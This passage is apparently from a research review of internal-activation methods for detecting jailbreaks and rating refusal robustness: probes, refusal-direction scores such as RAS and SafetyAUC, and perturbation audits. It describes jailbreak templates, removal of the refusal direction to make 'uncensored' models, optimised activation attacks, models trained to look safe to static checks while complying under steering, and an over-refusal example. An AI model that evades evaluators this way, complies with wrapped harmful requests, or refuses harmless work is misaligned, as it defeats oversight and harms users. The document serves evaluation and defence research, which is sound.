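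A larger probe did not solve the problem either. The probes compress each activation to 64 numbers before classifying it. When Doda raised this to 1,024, detection of wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3. The part of activation space that the original probes used contained only 2.4% to 3.5% of the squared length of the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts, compared with 9% to 13% for the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts.

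Doda then applied the same probes to every token. Software could locate the original request inside the template in 279 of the missed prompts, and in all 279 the probe's highest score within the request was above the threshold. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because safe prompts also contain high-scoring tokens. Taking the highest score over all tokens flagged every jailbreak, but also every safe prompt in XSTest.

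The order of the activations turned out to be more useful than their maximum. Doda compressed each token's activation to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as moves between a few unobserved states. One model learned from plain harmful prompts and the other from harmless ones. For a sequence z of T compressed activations, the score is

(1/T) × [log p(z under the harmful model) − log p(z under the harmless model)].

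| Model | Missed jailbreaks recovered | All wrapped requests flagged | Safe XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 236 of 250 | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 106 of 118 | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 310 of 328 | 97.0% | 6.0% |

Reading the whole sequence recovered 90% to 95% of the misses and also reduced false alarms. However, XSTest prompts are short questions, and Doda did not test harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, so the sequence score may respond partly to the templates. Doda also did not report which wrapped requests the models answered. The recovered prompts may therefore include many that the models refused.

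The results are compatible with those of Yin and colleagues, who combined many components instead of reading one activation. They also complicate Zhao and colleagues' advice to read the last token of the request, because inside a template the request may end well before the prompt does. A guard isn't given the position where the request ends, but an evaluator who built the attack knows it and can compare the probe's scores there and at the end of the prompt. If only the score at the end of the prompt is low, the probe is reading the wrong token. If both are low, the attack may have changed how the model represents the request.

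### Separating the goal from the framing

Another way to detect disguised requests is to separate what the user wants from how the prompt presents it, using the model's activations. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, or share a framing but differ in goal. They trained two small networks on a model's activations, one to give similar outputs for prompts with the same goal and the other to do so for prompts with the same framing. Their detector, FrameShield, learns the normal range of framings from about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags any prompt whose framing falls outside that range.

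On prompts from the same collection, a version that selects the most useful layer was 74% to 94% accurate across eight models, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads internal representations. The improvement in accuracy was 28 points on Qwen2.5-7B (from 66% to 94%) but only one point on Llama 3 (to 76%), where F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.69.

The separation of goal and framing was also incomplete. In Llama 3, the framing explained about 22% of the variance in the framing network's output, and the goal explained 18%.

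FrameShield scores how a request is framed, not whether it is harmful, so it could flag a harmless request with an unusual framing and miss a harmful one in plain words. It could help an evaluator explain why a harmfulness probe misses an attack, if the framing score is high where the harmfulness score is low. It is uncertain how well FrameShield handles new attack families, because the test framings came from the same process as the training framings.

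### Adding activations from the answer

A probe can classify a prompt as harmless even when the model is about to give a harmful answer. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations on the answer side help in such cases. They used diffusion language models, which start with an answer made of blanks and fill in many at a time over several rounds. Such a model computes activations for the blank positions before it fills any of them in.

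The researchers trained one linear probe on the prompt's activations and another on those of the blank answer. The training data contained 1,024 plain harmful requests and 1,024 harmless ones, and no jailbreaks. They also combined the two outputs in a weighted average. An attack counted as successful only if the detector let it through and the model then complied, which is the bottom-right cell of the four-cell table as a share of all attacks. The share of successes that a probe caught is therefore approximately

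1 − (ASR with the probe / ASR without it).

| Model and test | ASR without a probe | Successes caught, prompt probe | Successes caught, answer probe | Successes caught, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, PAIR | 100.0% | 98% | 70% | 99% |
| LLaDA-8B, ReNeLLM | 100.0% | 77% | 61% | 86% |
| LLaDA-8B, DIJA | 97.1% | 35% | 94% | 91% |
| LLaDA-8B, mean of nine tests | 63.3% | 82% | 82% | 95% |
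| Dream-7B, ReNeLLM | 100.0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| Dream-7B, DIJA | 94.3% | 16% | 53% | 76% |
| Dream-7B, mean of nine tests | 44.3% | 54% | 27% | 70% |

This test provides some of the most direct evidence on detection because it uses successful attacks by methods absent from the training data. On LLaDA, the two probes were equally good on average but missed different attacks. The prompt probe did badly on DIJA, an attack designed for diffusion models, and the answer probe did worse on PAIR. On Dream, even the two probes combined missed 87% of the successful ReNeLLM attacks.

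The extra coverage came with slightly more over-refusal. On LLaDA, the share of safe XSTest prompts refused by either the model or the detector rose from 12.2% with no probe to 15.6% with the combination. It was 20.0% with the answer probe alone.

Ordinary language models have no blank answer to read, but an evaluator can read their activations while they write. *TrajGuard* (2026) does this for cases where detection from the prompt fails, checking whether the activations drift towards a region typical of harmful instructions. This takes more computation than a probe on the prompt because the model must first start to answer.

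### Training a probe on success instead of harm

An evaluator who wants to catch attacks that work could train the probe on outcomes. Luo and colleagues did this with their attention readings, labelling each prompt by whether the model had complied. The AUROC for separating successful from failed attacks rose from 0.220 to 0.930 on requests outside the training folds. It was still 0.875 when they left out one family of templates at a time. On WildJailbreak it was 0.725, compared with 0.651 for the best text-only classifier they tried there.

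An older study by Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), had much less encouraging results. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict which would succeed against five open models. On methods seen in training, accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. They then took the ten most successful methods and left each out of training in turn. Mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only the probes on a Mistral model with little safety training did consistently well.

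Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the disagreement. Luo and colleagues' attack families all put the same 100 requests into templates. Kirch and colleagues used far more varied methods. They also measured accuracy at a fixed threshold instead of AUROC.

Outcome labels have practical drawbacks too. The model must answer every training prompt, the labels include the judge's errors, and they apply only to that model. A probe trained to predict whether attacks succeed also does not test whether the model represents harm, so it cannot help explain why refusal failed.

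### Text classifiers on the same attacks

A separate classifier that reads only the text may catch the same attacks without access to the model. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, the text classifiers WildGuard and Qwen3Guard scored a macro-F1 of 0.880 and 0.877, respectively, over the ten datasets. The internal detector beat both only on Llama 3. On SALAD-Bench, it beat WildGuard (0.970) on Gemma-2B and both Qwen models, but on WildJailbreak, WildGuard scored 0.978, higher than the detector on any model. Two versions of Llama Guard scored only 0.599 and 0.666 overall, so a comparison with Llama Guard alone can make an internal method look better than it is.

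Such comparisons also need to use the same prompts for both methods, and it is not always clear that they do. Farzam and colleagues report 60% accuracy for Llama Guard on one set of jailbreaks and 96% for FrameShield on Llama 3. If all the prompts were harmful, these accuracies would give F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.98. The reported scores are 0.75 and 0.86, so the test may have included harmless prompts for FrameShield but not for Llama Guard.

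Luo and colleagues compared how well the methods rank successful attacks above failed ones. On 350 WildJailbreak prompts, of which 133 succeeded, Llama Guard had an AUROC of 0.625, and their own harmfulness score had one of 0.359. But Llama Guard had also judged the answers, so its errors as a detector and as a judge may be related.

An evaluator can also use the protected model as a text classifier by asking it whether a prompt is malicious. Fomin found that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 68.2% of injections hidden in documents, at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, while asking the same model caught 46.0%.

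Results from a developer's deployed system favour using a probe and a text classifier together. Cunningham and colleagues compared a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with text classifiers on the same attacks. Fewer attacks succeeded against the probe than against the smallest classifier, and the probe almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. A combination of the probe and a small classifier did best. Attackers can defeat a probe by optimising their prompts against it, but a separate text classifier may be largely unaffected, as *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found for prompt injection.

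### Forecasting failures on new attacks

None of these detection results shows that an internal score can forecast failures, because in each case the detector takes the new attack as input. A forecast must use only tests that were available before the attack existed.

*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the closest work on internal scores, rates whole models without generating any answers. It runs a model on harmless and jailbreak conversations and records the model's activations just before each reply. It estimates a normal region of activation space from the harmless conversations, then measures the angle at which each conversation moves away from this region. The model's score is the distance between the distributions of angles for jailbreak and harmless conversations, which is larger when the model's activations separate the two more clearly.

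Lin and colleagues report that, across more than 40 models and 20 attack strategies, rankings by this score closely matched rankings from ordinary attack tests while using less than 1% of the resources. In one comparison, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training had greater separation than both the base version and a version without its safety training. This does not fit easily with Zhang and colleagues' finding that too much separation also went with weaker robustness.

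The score could greatly reduce the computation an evaluator needs. But it takes jailbreak prompts as input, and matching the results of existing attack tests doesn't show that it can predict the results of new ones. The comparison also omits the obvious baseline, the refusal score on the same jailbreak prompts.

Output-based methods can also predict susceptibility to jailbreaks. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) compared the behaviour of 82 models from 24 providers and used results for models already tested to predict which others were susceptible. The method needed about 98% fewer test prompts than a full evaluation, and its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. An internal score would have to improve on forecasts like these to justify asking for white-box access.

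A direct test would use models from separate pretraining runs, because Chang and colleagues found that models from the same run have almost the same weaknesses. For each model, the evaluator would measure a refusal score R and an internal score I on known attack families, then the attack success rate on families that played no part in either score or in training the probe. Next, the evaluator would fit

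ASR on new families = a + b × R + c × I

to some of the models and predict the rest, once with I and once without it. If including I does not reduce the error, the internal score adds nothing to the refusal score as a forecast.

The number of models matters as much as the number of prompts. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.6 between a score and later failures has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. With 40 models, the interval is about 0.35 to 0.77, which is still too wide to distinguish two scores of similar quality. Chang and colleagues' 75 pretraining runs would make a better test, although the models are very small.

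## Measuring the refusal direction and comparing versions of a model

A developer who fine-tunes a model may save dozens of checkpoints, and any of them may refuse less than the one before. A behavioural benchmark requires generating and judging hundreds of answers for each checkpoint. Several research groups have therefore tried to rate a whole model from its activations alone. The simplest rating measures how far harmful requests still push a model's activations along the refusal direction.

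### One direction that controls refusal

The refusal direction became a standard object of study after Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and every chat-template token after the request. They tested these candidate directions on 64 other prompts and kept the one that did most to stop refusals when removed and to cause them when added, while otherwise changing the model as little as possible.

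Arditi and colleagues then ran two tests on fresh prompts. In the first, they removed the chosen direction from the activations while each model responded to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these requests. Without the direction, the models refused far fewer and gave answers that a judge model, Llama Guard 2, classified as unsafe. In the second test, they added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, and the models began to refuse those too. For example, one Gemma model refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

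Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, because removing it stopped most refusals and adding it was enough to cause them. This doesn't make it the only direction that matters, since Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction was also sufficient for refusal in Llama 3.

It is also unclear whether the direction represents harm, the decision to refuse or both, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and accepted nearly all the harmless ones. The reply about yoga suggests both, since the model falsely judged the request dangerous and gave that as its reason. This ambiguity may not matter much to an evaluator who only wants to know whether a checkpoint still refuses, but it matters more to one who wants to know why a checkpoint stopped refusing.

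### From a direction to a score in five stages

In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the refusal direction to compare variants of the same model. Their Refusal Alignment Score (RAS) measures how far a variant has moved from a reference model, the developer's official chat version. They tested it on variants of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B.

1. **Directions.** For each layer l of the reference model, they compute a refusal direction rₗ from 11 harmful and 11 harmless prompts. They read the last token before the answer, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mostly reflect refusal.
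2. **Layers.** They choose by hand a run of neighbouring layers in which the direction separates harmful from harmless prompts clearly and steadily. For Llama these are layers 22 to 30, for Gemma 27 to 29 and for Qwen 22 to 26.
3. **Alignment.** For any model M, U(M) is the average of cos(h, rₗ) over the chosen layers and the 11 harmful prompts, where h is the model's activation. J(M) is the same average over 11 jailbreak versions of those prompts.
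4. **Calibration.** They combine the two averages and measure the drop from the reference:

   s(M) = 0.5 × U(M) + 0.5 × J(M), and d(M) = s(reference) − s(M).

   They then use five to seven other variants with known ASRs to set the scale. The anchor b is the median drop among the variants with an ASR of at least 80%. A multiplier γ adjusts for how much ASR rises with a given drop in each family. The score is

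   RAS(M) = 100 / (1 + exp[5 × (γ × d(M)/b − 0.75)]).

5. **Scoring.** With all these settings fixed, they run a new variant on the 22 harmful and jailbreak prompts and apply the formula. The variant does not have to generate any answers.

The multiplier comes from the calibration variants. For each one, Huang and colleagues divide the rise in ASR over the reference by d/b. The median of these ratios is α for the family, and

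γ = 1 + 0.5 × (α / median α of the three families − 1).

This gives about 0.97 for Llama, 1.27 for Gemma and 1.00 for Qwen, so the same relative drop costs a Gemma variant the most.

In a hypothetical example, a variant's alignment is 0.12 below the reference, the anchor is 0.20 and the multiplier is 1.1. The adjusted drop is 1.1 × 0.12/0.20 = 0.66, and the score is 100/(1 + exp[5 × (0.66 − 0.75)]), or about 61. With the same multiplier, a variant whose drop equals the anchor would score about 15. The reference, with a drop of zero, scores about 98.

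Every reference model gets the same score of 98, however it behaves. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the Llama reference complied with 10.6% of harmful requests, the Gemma reference with 23.0% and the Qwen reference with 23.6%. A score of 98 therefore means that a model is about as aligned with the refusal direction as the official release, not that it is 98% safe. The constants 5 and 0.75 are also choices. Changing the 0.75 to other plausible values moved scores by up to 20 points on average without changing the order of the models, so a fixed pass mark would mean little.

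### How closely the score follows the benchmark

Huang and colleagues tested RAS on 18 variants not used in calibration, six from each family. They compared it with 100 × (1 − ASR), using plain harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark and the judge model from SORRY-Bench. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, was 0.934 (95% interval 0.83 to 0.98). The Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was 0.851 (0.64 to 0.94). The two measures agreed on which variant was safer in 83% of all pairs.

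Part of this success comes from the easy contrast between ordinary variants and those whose makers deliberately weakened refusal. Judging by their names, eight of the 18 variants are of the second kind. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs a score would get right on average if it separated the two groups but ordered the variants within each group at random.

| Family | Pearson | Spearman | Pairs in the right order | Expected from the easy contrast alone |
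|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.926 | 0.943 | 14 of 15 | 11.5 |
| Gemma | 0.994 | 0.771 | 12 of 15 | 12 |
| Qwen | 0.952 | 0.943 | 14 of 15 | 12 |

For Gemma, RAS did no better than this crude rule would, despite its nearly perfect Pearson correlation. For Llama and Qwen, it got two or three more pairs right than the rule would. With six variants per family, this is weak evidence that RAS can rank ordinary checkpoints, which differ far less than these variants do.

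The contrast is also easy because a common way to make an "uncensored" model is to suppress the refusal direction, the same direction RAS measures. Huang and colleagues weakened refusal this way in the Llama reference over 12 steps. Alignment on plain harmful requests fell steadily from 0.283 to −0.153, while ASR rose from 10.6% to 90.3%. The score tracks this kind of damage well, but a model can lose its refusals in other ways. The table compares some of the Llama variants used for calibration with one of these weakened versions. The last column gives scores calculated from the published alignments with the RAS formula.

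| Llama-3.1-8B variant | Alignment, plain requests | Alignment, jailbreaks | ASR | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official release | 0.283 | 0.193 | 10.6% | 98 |
| Nemotron-Nano | 0.074 | 0.047 | 28.1% | 81 |
| Fireplace2 | 0.088 | 0.010 | 35.8% | 79 |
| Official release after four weakening steps | 0.051 | −0.047 | 44.8% | 67 |
| Lexi-Uncensored-V2 | 0.064 | −0.057 | 93.9% | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Uncensored | −0.074 | −0.131 | 63.3% | 35 |

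Lexi-Uncensored-V2 complied with 93.9% of the harmful requests, yet its alignment is middling and almost the same as that of a model with half its ASR. Its score is about twice that of another uncensored variant that complied less often. An evaluator who used RAS to decide which checkpoints to test might have given Lexi low priority. Lexi was one of the variants used to set the scale, so this is not a failed prediction, but fitting the scale to it did not help. Among the 18 held-out variants, Aion-RP also scored much higher than its behaviour justified. Huang and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they suggest that the prompts may differ too much or that refusal may change while the model writes.

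A more basic limit is that the study both calibrates and validates the score against ASR, using the same requests and the same judge. The results support RAS as a low-compute proxy for the benchmark, but they don't show that it detects anything the benchmark misses. Any errors by the judge also affect both RAS and the ASR it is compared with. The score includes jailbreak prompts but HEx-PHI does not, so the study also doesn't show how well RAS tracks the success of jailbreaks. One could test this by trying new jailbreaks on checkpoints with equal refusal scores but different RAS values.

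### What the saving in time depends on

For five variants, RAS was 3.2 times faster than the benchmark on Llama, 18 times faster on Qwen and 80.5 times faster on Gemma. These figures leave out the time spent choosing layers by hand and, more importantly, the time needed to measure ASR for the reference and calibration models. If T stands for time, RAS saves time overall once the number of variants exceeds

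(T for setup + T for calibration ASR) / (T per benchmark run − T per RAS score).

If a calibration model takes as long to benchmark as any other variant, a developer who has not yet calibrated RAS needs to test 11 checkpoints for Llama, or seven for Gemma or Qwen, to recover the time spent on calibration. RAS therefore suits a developer who tests many versions of one model, but it is poorly suited to an outside evaluator who has only two or three.

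The small number of prompts seems to be less of a problem. Huang and colleagues built four more sets of 11 prompts per type and recomputed the Llama reference's refusal directions. The directions from different sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.939, and the lowest average for any pair of sets was 0.888. They ran this check only on the reference model, so the rankings of other variants might still change with the prompts.

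### Scores for models with different origins

RAS compares a variant's activations with directions from the reference, so it works only if both models represent information in the same coordinates. Variants of one pretrained model usually do, but models from separate pretraining runs do not. Chang and colleagues found that weaknesses differ most between separate runs, so a score that worked across them would be especially useful.

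N-GLARE, by Lin and colleagues, avoids the problem by comparing a model's activations only with one another. The version used for ranking averages two ratios. The first compares how clearly jailbreak conversations and plain harmful requests each separate from harmless conversations. The second takes jailbreak conversations and copies of them in which the model's replies are refusals, and compares the lowest and highest separation between the two over the course of a conversation.

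These rankings depend noticeably on the prompts. Lin and colleagues used four collections of jailbreak conversations, and the rankings from different collections had an average Kendall correlation of 0.54. This correlation is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in reverse order, so if there are no ties, changing the collection reverses about 23% of pairs on average.

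Lin and colleagues also describe N-GLARE as an early warning during training. They fine-tuned one model towards safe answers and, in other runs, towards harmful ones. In 74% of the runs towards safe answers, the separation between jailbreaks and written-in refusals changed before the refusal rate did, by a median of 4.4 training steps. The separation gave little warning of changes in the share of unsafe answers, changing earlier in 45% of cases and later in 48%.

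*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure whether a model recognises danger, separately from how it responds. At the last token before the answer, the protocol identifies the 100 vocabulary tokens that each layer's activation most strongly prepares the model to use later. It counts how many of these are on a fixed list of 170 safety words, covering refusal, risk and illegality, and adds up the counts over the layers. SafetyAUC is the AUROC of this total for separating 313 harmful StrongREJECT requests from 320 harmless prompts with alarming wording.

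| Model | SafetyAUC | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | 2.2% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 6.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 4.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training (SafeRL) | 0.976 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with the refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 90.4% | 0.0% |

The SafeRL model appears to recognise harmful requests without refusing them. Its SafetyAUC is as high as the ordinary Qwen3-4B's, but the StrongREJECT judge rated over a third of its answers harmful. The answers typically say that the request is illegal and then suggest an alternative. Prosvirnin and colleagues suspect that the judge wrongly scored these suggestions as harmful help, and that the keyword search missed refusals that had no stock phrase. If they are right, the benchmark result was a false alarm that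 the internal score can help correct. Human labels for a sample of the answers could settle this, but the paper reports none.

With its refusal direction removed, the model had a SafetyAUC of 0.593, which Prosvirnin and colleagues interpret as a loss of its ability to recognise danger. But the list of safety words includes words of refusal, so the score would also fall if the model still recognised danger but had stopped preparing to refuse. This is plausible because Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning their models to comply barely changed the harmfulness signal. Separate word lists for danger and refusal would help distinguish the two explanations.

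Prosvirnin and colleagues also used the protocol to study quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 changed SafetyAUC by at most 0.011. At 4 bits, it fell by 0.041 for Qwen3-1.7B and hardly changed for the larger ordinary models. But in all three ordinary Qwen models, words of compliance became more common on harmful requests relative to harmless ones. The researchers call this the main vulnerability of quantized models.

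The behavioural results so far do not support this. At 4 bits, the share of harmful answers fell from 20.4% to 18.8% for Qwen3-1.7B, stayed at 4.8% for Qwen3-4B and fell from 6.7% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B. The tests used only plain requests, so the internal change could still be a sign of weakness against jailbreaks.

| Score | Models it can compare | What it needs besides activations | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
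| RAS | Variants of one official release | ASR for the reference and calibration variants | Follows ASR at lower cost |
| N-GLARE | Models from different families | Harmless and jailbreak conversations | Reproduces rankings from attack tests at lower cost |
| SafetyAUC | Different models, or one model at several precisions | A fixed word list | Measures recognition of danger separately from behaviour |

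Of the three, only SafetyAUC is meant to measure something that a refusal score cannot. It is also the hardest to validate, because it could agree with behaviour without measuring recognition, and if the two disagree, either measure could be wrong.

### One refusal direction or many

All this assumes that one number can summarise refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) disputed the single-direction account, reporting that several independent directions can control refusal and that these form what they call concept cones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether different kinds of refusal have different directions.

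In one study, researchers computed refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts that models should decline or tend to decline. Some sets contained harmful requests, such as hate speech or help with crime. Others contained questions that lacked essential information, tasks beyond the model's abilities, or questions that treated the model as a person. One set contained harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between pairs of directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or ability.

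Adding any of the directions nevertheless had much the same effect. Each of the 11 made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should decline and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person led to replies about not being human, and the direction for incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control for how often the model refuses. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because at these strengths the model refuses nearly everything, which leaves little room for differences to show. At lower strengths, the directions for missing information or ability took effect more gradually, though the balance between correct and mistaken refusals was similar.

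The removal tests are better evidence for a shared component. On Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions reversed at most 14% of refusals in a mixed test set, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets reversed 81%. Removing the mixture direction reversed 87% on Qwen and 70% on Llama 3. On Qwen, removing some of the individual directions also had large effects, reversing up to 74% of refusals.

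The mixture does so well partly because it overlaps with every kind of refusal more than any single kind overlaps with another. If 11 vectors of equal length all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, their average has a cosine similarity of √((1 + 10 × 0.5)/11), or about 0.74, with each of them.

The paper reports that refusals of harmful requests collapsed when the main safety direction was removed. This is puzzling because its table shows that the removal reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals in the mixed set. That effect is also far smaller than the one Arditi and colleagues found, although they tested only harmful requests.

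Joad and colleagues looked for the shared component with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of features, many of which people can interpret. A few features were active in many kinds of refusal, and many more appeared in only one or two. Strengthening ten refusal features at a time generally increased refusals on Gemma and Llama, while strengthening ten random features had a much weaker and less regular effect. This suggests that different kinds of refusal share a few features and also use more specialised ones, at least in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

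### What one number can miss

A common core makes a single score reasonable for detecting a general loss of refusal. If a change to the model weakens this core, alignment should fall for nearly every harmful request, as it did when Huang and colleagues weakened refusal step by step. The specialised directions are a problem when a checkpoint loses refusal for only one kind of harm.

RAS could barely change if fine-tuning removed a model's refusal for only one kind of harm, whereas a benchmark that reports results by category would show the failure. Suppose that each of the 11 harmful prompts used for RAS covered a different kind of harm, and that fine-tuning removed refusal for one kind in Llama-3.1-8B. Suppose also that alignment for that prompt and its jailbreak version fell by 0.406, the average drop in a variant that complied with 93% of harmful requests. If the other ten prompts were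 unaffected, the average alignment would fall by 0.406/11, or 0.037, and RAS would go from 97.7 to 96.4.

The opposite error can occur when a model refuses through a different mechanism. One Gemma variant, fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, had lower alignment than the official release on both plain requests and jailbreaks, so RAS would rate it as less safe. Yet it complied with only 7.6% of harmful requests, compared with 23.0% for the release. The variant may rely on other refusal directions, or the fine-tuning may have shifted its activations in ways unrelated to refusal.

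An evaluator could reduce both errors by computing a separate direction and score for each kind of harm. This would take more prompts and calibration data, and none of these studies tests whether it improves the rankings. Until a study does, a drop in RAS is a good reason to test a checkpoint early, but a high score doesn't justify skipping the benchmark.

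## Perturbing the model to see how easily refusal gives way

RAS, N-GLARE and SafetyAUC only observe a model, so they, like a refusal score, don't measure how large a change would make it stop refusing. A model that refuses every request in a benchmark might have robust refusals, or a small internal change might be enough to make it comply. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what static checks certify and what an intervention can reach. They built models with such a gap to show that it can exist.

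### Three models built to look safe

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies each of three small chat models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B). They trained one copy to comply openly with harmful requests. They trained the other, which they call the dissociated model, to refuse in ordinary use but comply when someone adds a particular vector to its activations at one middle layer. The vector points from the base model's average activation on harmful requests to that of the openly harmful copy, and it is 6% as long as a typical activation. Adding it to the base model changes that model's behaviour very little.

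On 60 plain harmful requests, the base versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen complied 0%, 2% and 13% of the time, and the dissociated versions 0%, 0% and 5%. The two versions also answered harmless questions at almost the same rate. The second static check was a probe, trained on the base model's activations to tell refusals from harmful answers. Its AUROC was about 1.0 on both versions of all three models, so it did not reveal any change.

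Both checks could have been stronger. The behavioural tests included only 15 jailbreak prompts. The dissociated Llama complied with five and its base model with none. The other two dissociated models each differed from their base by one prompt, in opposite directions. Jiang and colleagues attribute these differences to chance (p = 0.06 for Llama), but a larger jailbreak test might have detected a real difference for Llama.

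The probe read the tokens of the answer, where refusals and harmful answers differ so plainly that it was almost certain to succeed on either version. The last token of the prompt was more revealing. There, the dissociated models' middle-layer activations had moved 98% to 99% of the way from the base model's average towards the harmful copy's, measured along the line between the two. Jiang and colleagues point out that an auditor cannot compute this line without first making a harmful copy. But an auditor who has the base model could compare the two versions' activations at that token directly, much as RAS does, and the study doesn't report such a test. The dissociated models therefore passed two particular static checks, but others might have flagged them.

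### Compliance under small perturbations

The main intervention is an optimised attack on the same middle layer. For each prompt, the attack searches for a perturbation δ, a set of vectors added to the activations, that makes the model most likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is how to". At each of 16 steps, it computes which way to change δ, moves δ in that direction, and shrinks it if it exceeds a size limit. The limit matches the size of the vector used in training, but the attack is not given that vector's direction.

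The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer, according to HarmBench's judge.

| Test | Gemma base | Gemma dissociated | Llama base | Llama dissociated | Qwen base | Qwen dissociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 13% | 5% |
| Optimised perturbation | 3% | 54% | 9% | 86% | 48% | 82% |
| Random perturbation of the same size | 1% | 0% | 5% | 1% | 12% | 7% |
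| Steering along the trained direction | 0% | 96% | 8% | 83% | 17% | 88% |
| Activations copied into the base model | 0% | 17% | 2% | 55% | 13% | 43% |

The steering result mostly confirms that the training worked, because the models had been trained to comply under the same steering. The optimised attack is better evidence because its direction was found by optimisation rather than supplied in advance.

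For the last row, Jiang and colleagues copied each version's middle-layer activations into the unmodified base model, which then produced the answer. With the dissociated model's activations, the base model wrote fluent text that was harmful in 17% to 55% of cases. These activations were therefore enough to cause some harmful answers without the dissociated model's later layers.

The exact rates deserve some caution. Jiang and colleagues tested the optimised attack on the same 100 HarmBench requests they had used to select a checkpoint for each dissociated model, though they used separate requests for the copying test. The study reports only labels from an automated judge, and an attack that forces an agreeable opening may produce answers that sound compliant but contain nothing useful.

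### Why the test needs a random control and a base model

Any large enough disturbance can make a model behave oddly, so the evaluator needs to know whether the direction of the perturbation matters or only its size. To test this, the evaluator uses a random control, which is a perturbation of the same size in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 entries, so the cosine similarity is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A random perturbation therefore moves the activations only about 2% as far along the targeted direction as a targeted perturbation does. In the dissociated models, random perturbations produced harmful answers at most 7% of the time, so these models' weakness was specific to certain directions.

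Random noise can sometimes make a model less safe. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added random noise to the activations at every layer of several open models and found that harmful answers rose by up to 27%. They had searched for noise levels that changed the results significantly but left the text readable. Their finding therefore shows that such levels exist for most of the models, not that any small amount of noise is dangerous. An evaluator who steered one of these models at a similar strength without a random control could easily mistake general fragility for a specific weakness.

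A direction computed for an unrelated purpose is a poor substitute for a random direction as a control. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that vectors meant to change other behaviours also shift attack success rates, and links this to their partial overlap with the refusal direction. The evaluator can check for this overlap by computing the cosine similarity between any control vector and the refusal direction.

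The other comparison is with the base model, to which Jiang and colleagues applied every intervention in the same way. For Qwen, the attack succeeded on 82% of requests to the dissociated version and 48% of requests to the base model, so the training had added 34 points, compared with 77 for Llama. Without the base model for comparison, the full 82% could be mistaken for a hidden weakness created by the training. The openly harmful copy serves as an upper reference because it shows how much compliance the same judge records when a model no longer refuses.

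### A score for vulnerability

Success rates depend on how strong a perturbation the evaluator allows. To take its size into account, Jiang and colleagues propose the Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS). A reward model, which is a model trained to rate answers, gives each answer a harmlessness score S, where higher is safer. If y is the normal answer and y′ the answer under perturbation δ, then

LVS = max(S(y) − S(y′), 0) / (ln(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001),

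where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation and the small constant prevents division by zero. The score for a model is the median over prompts.

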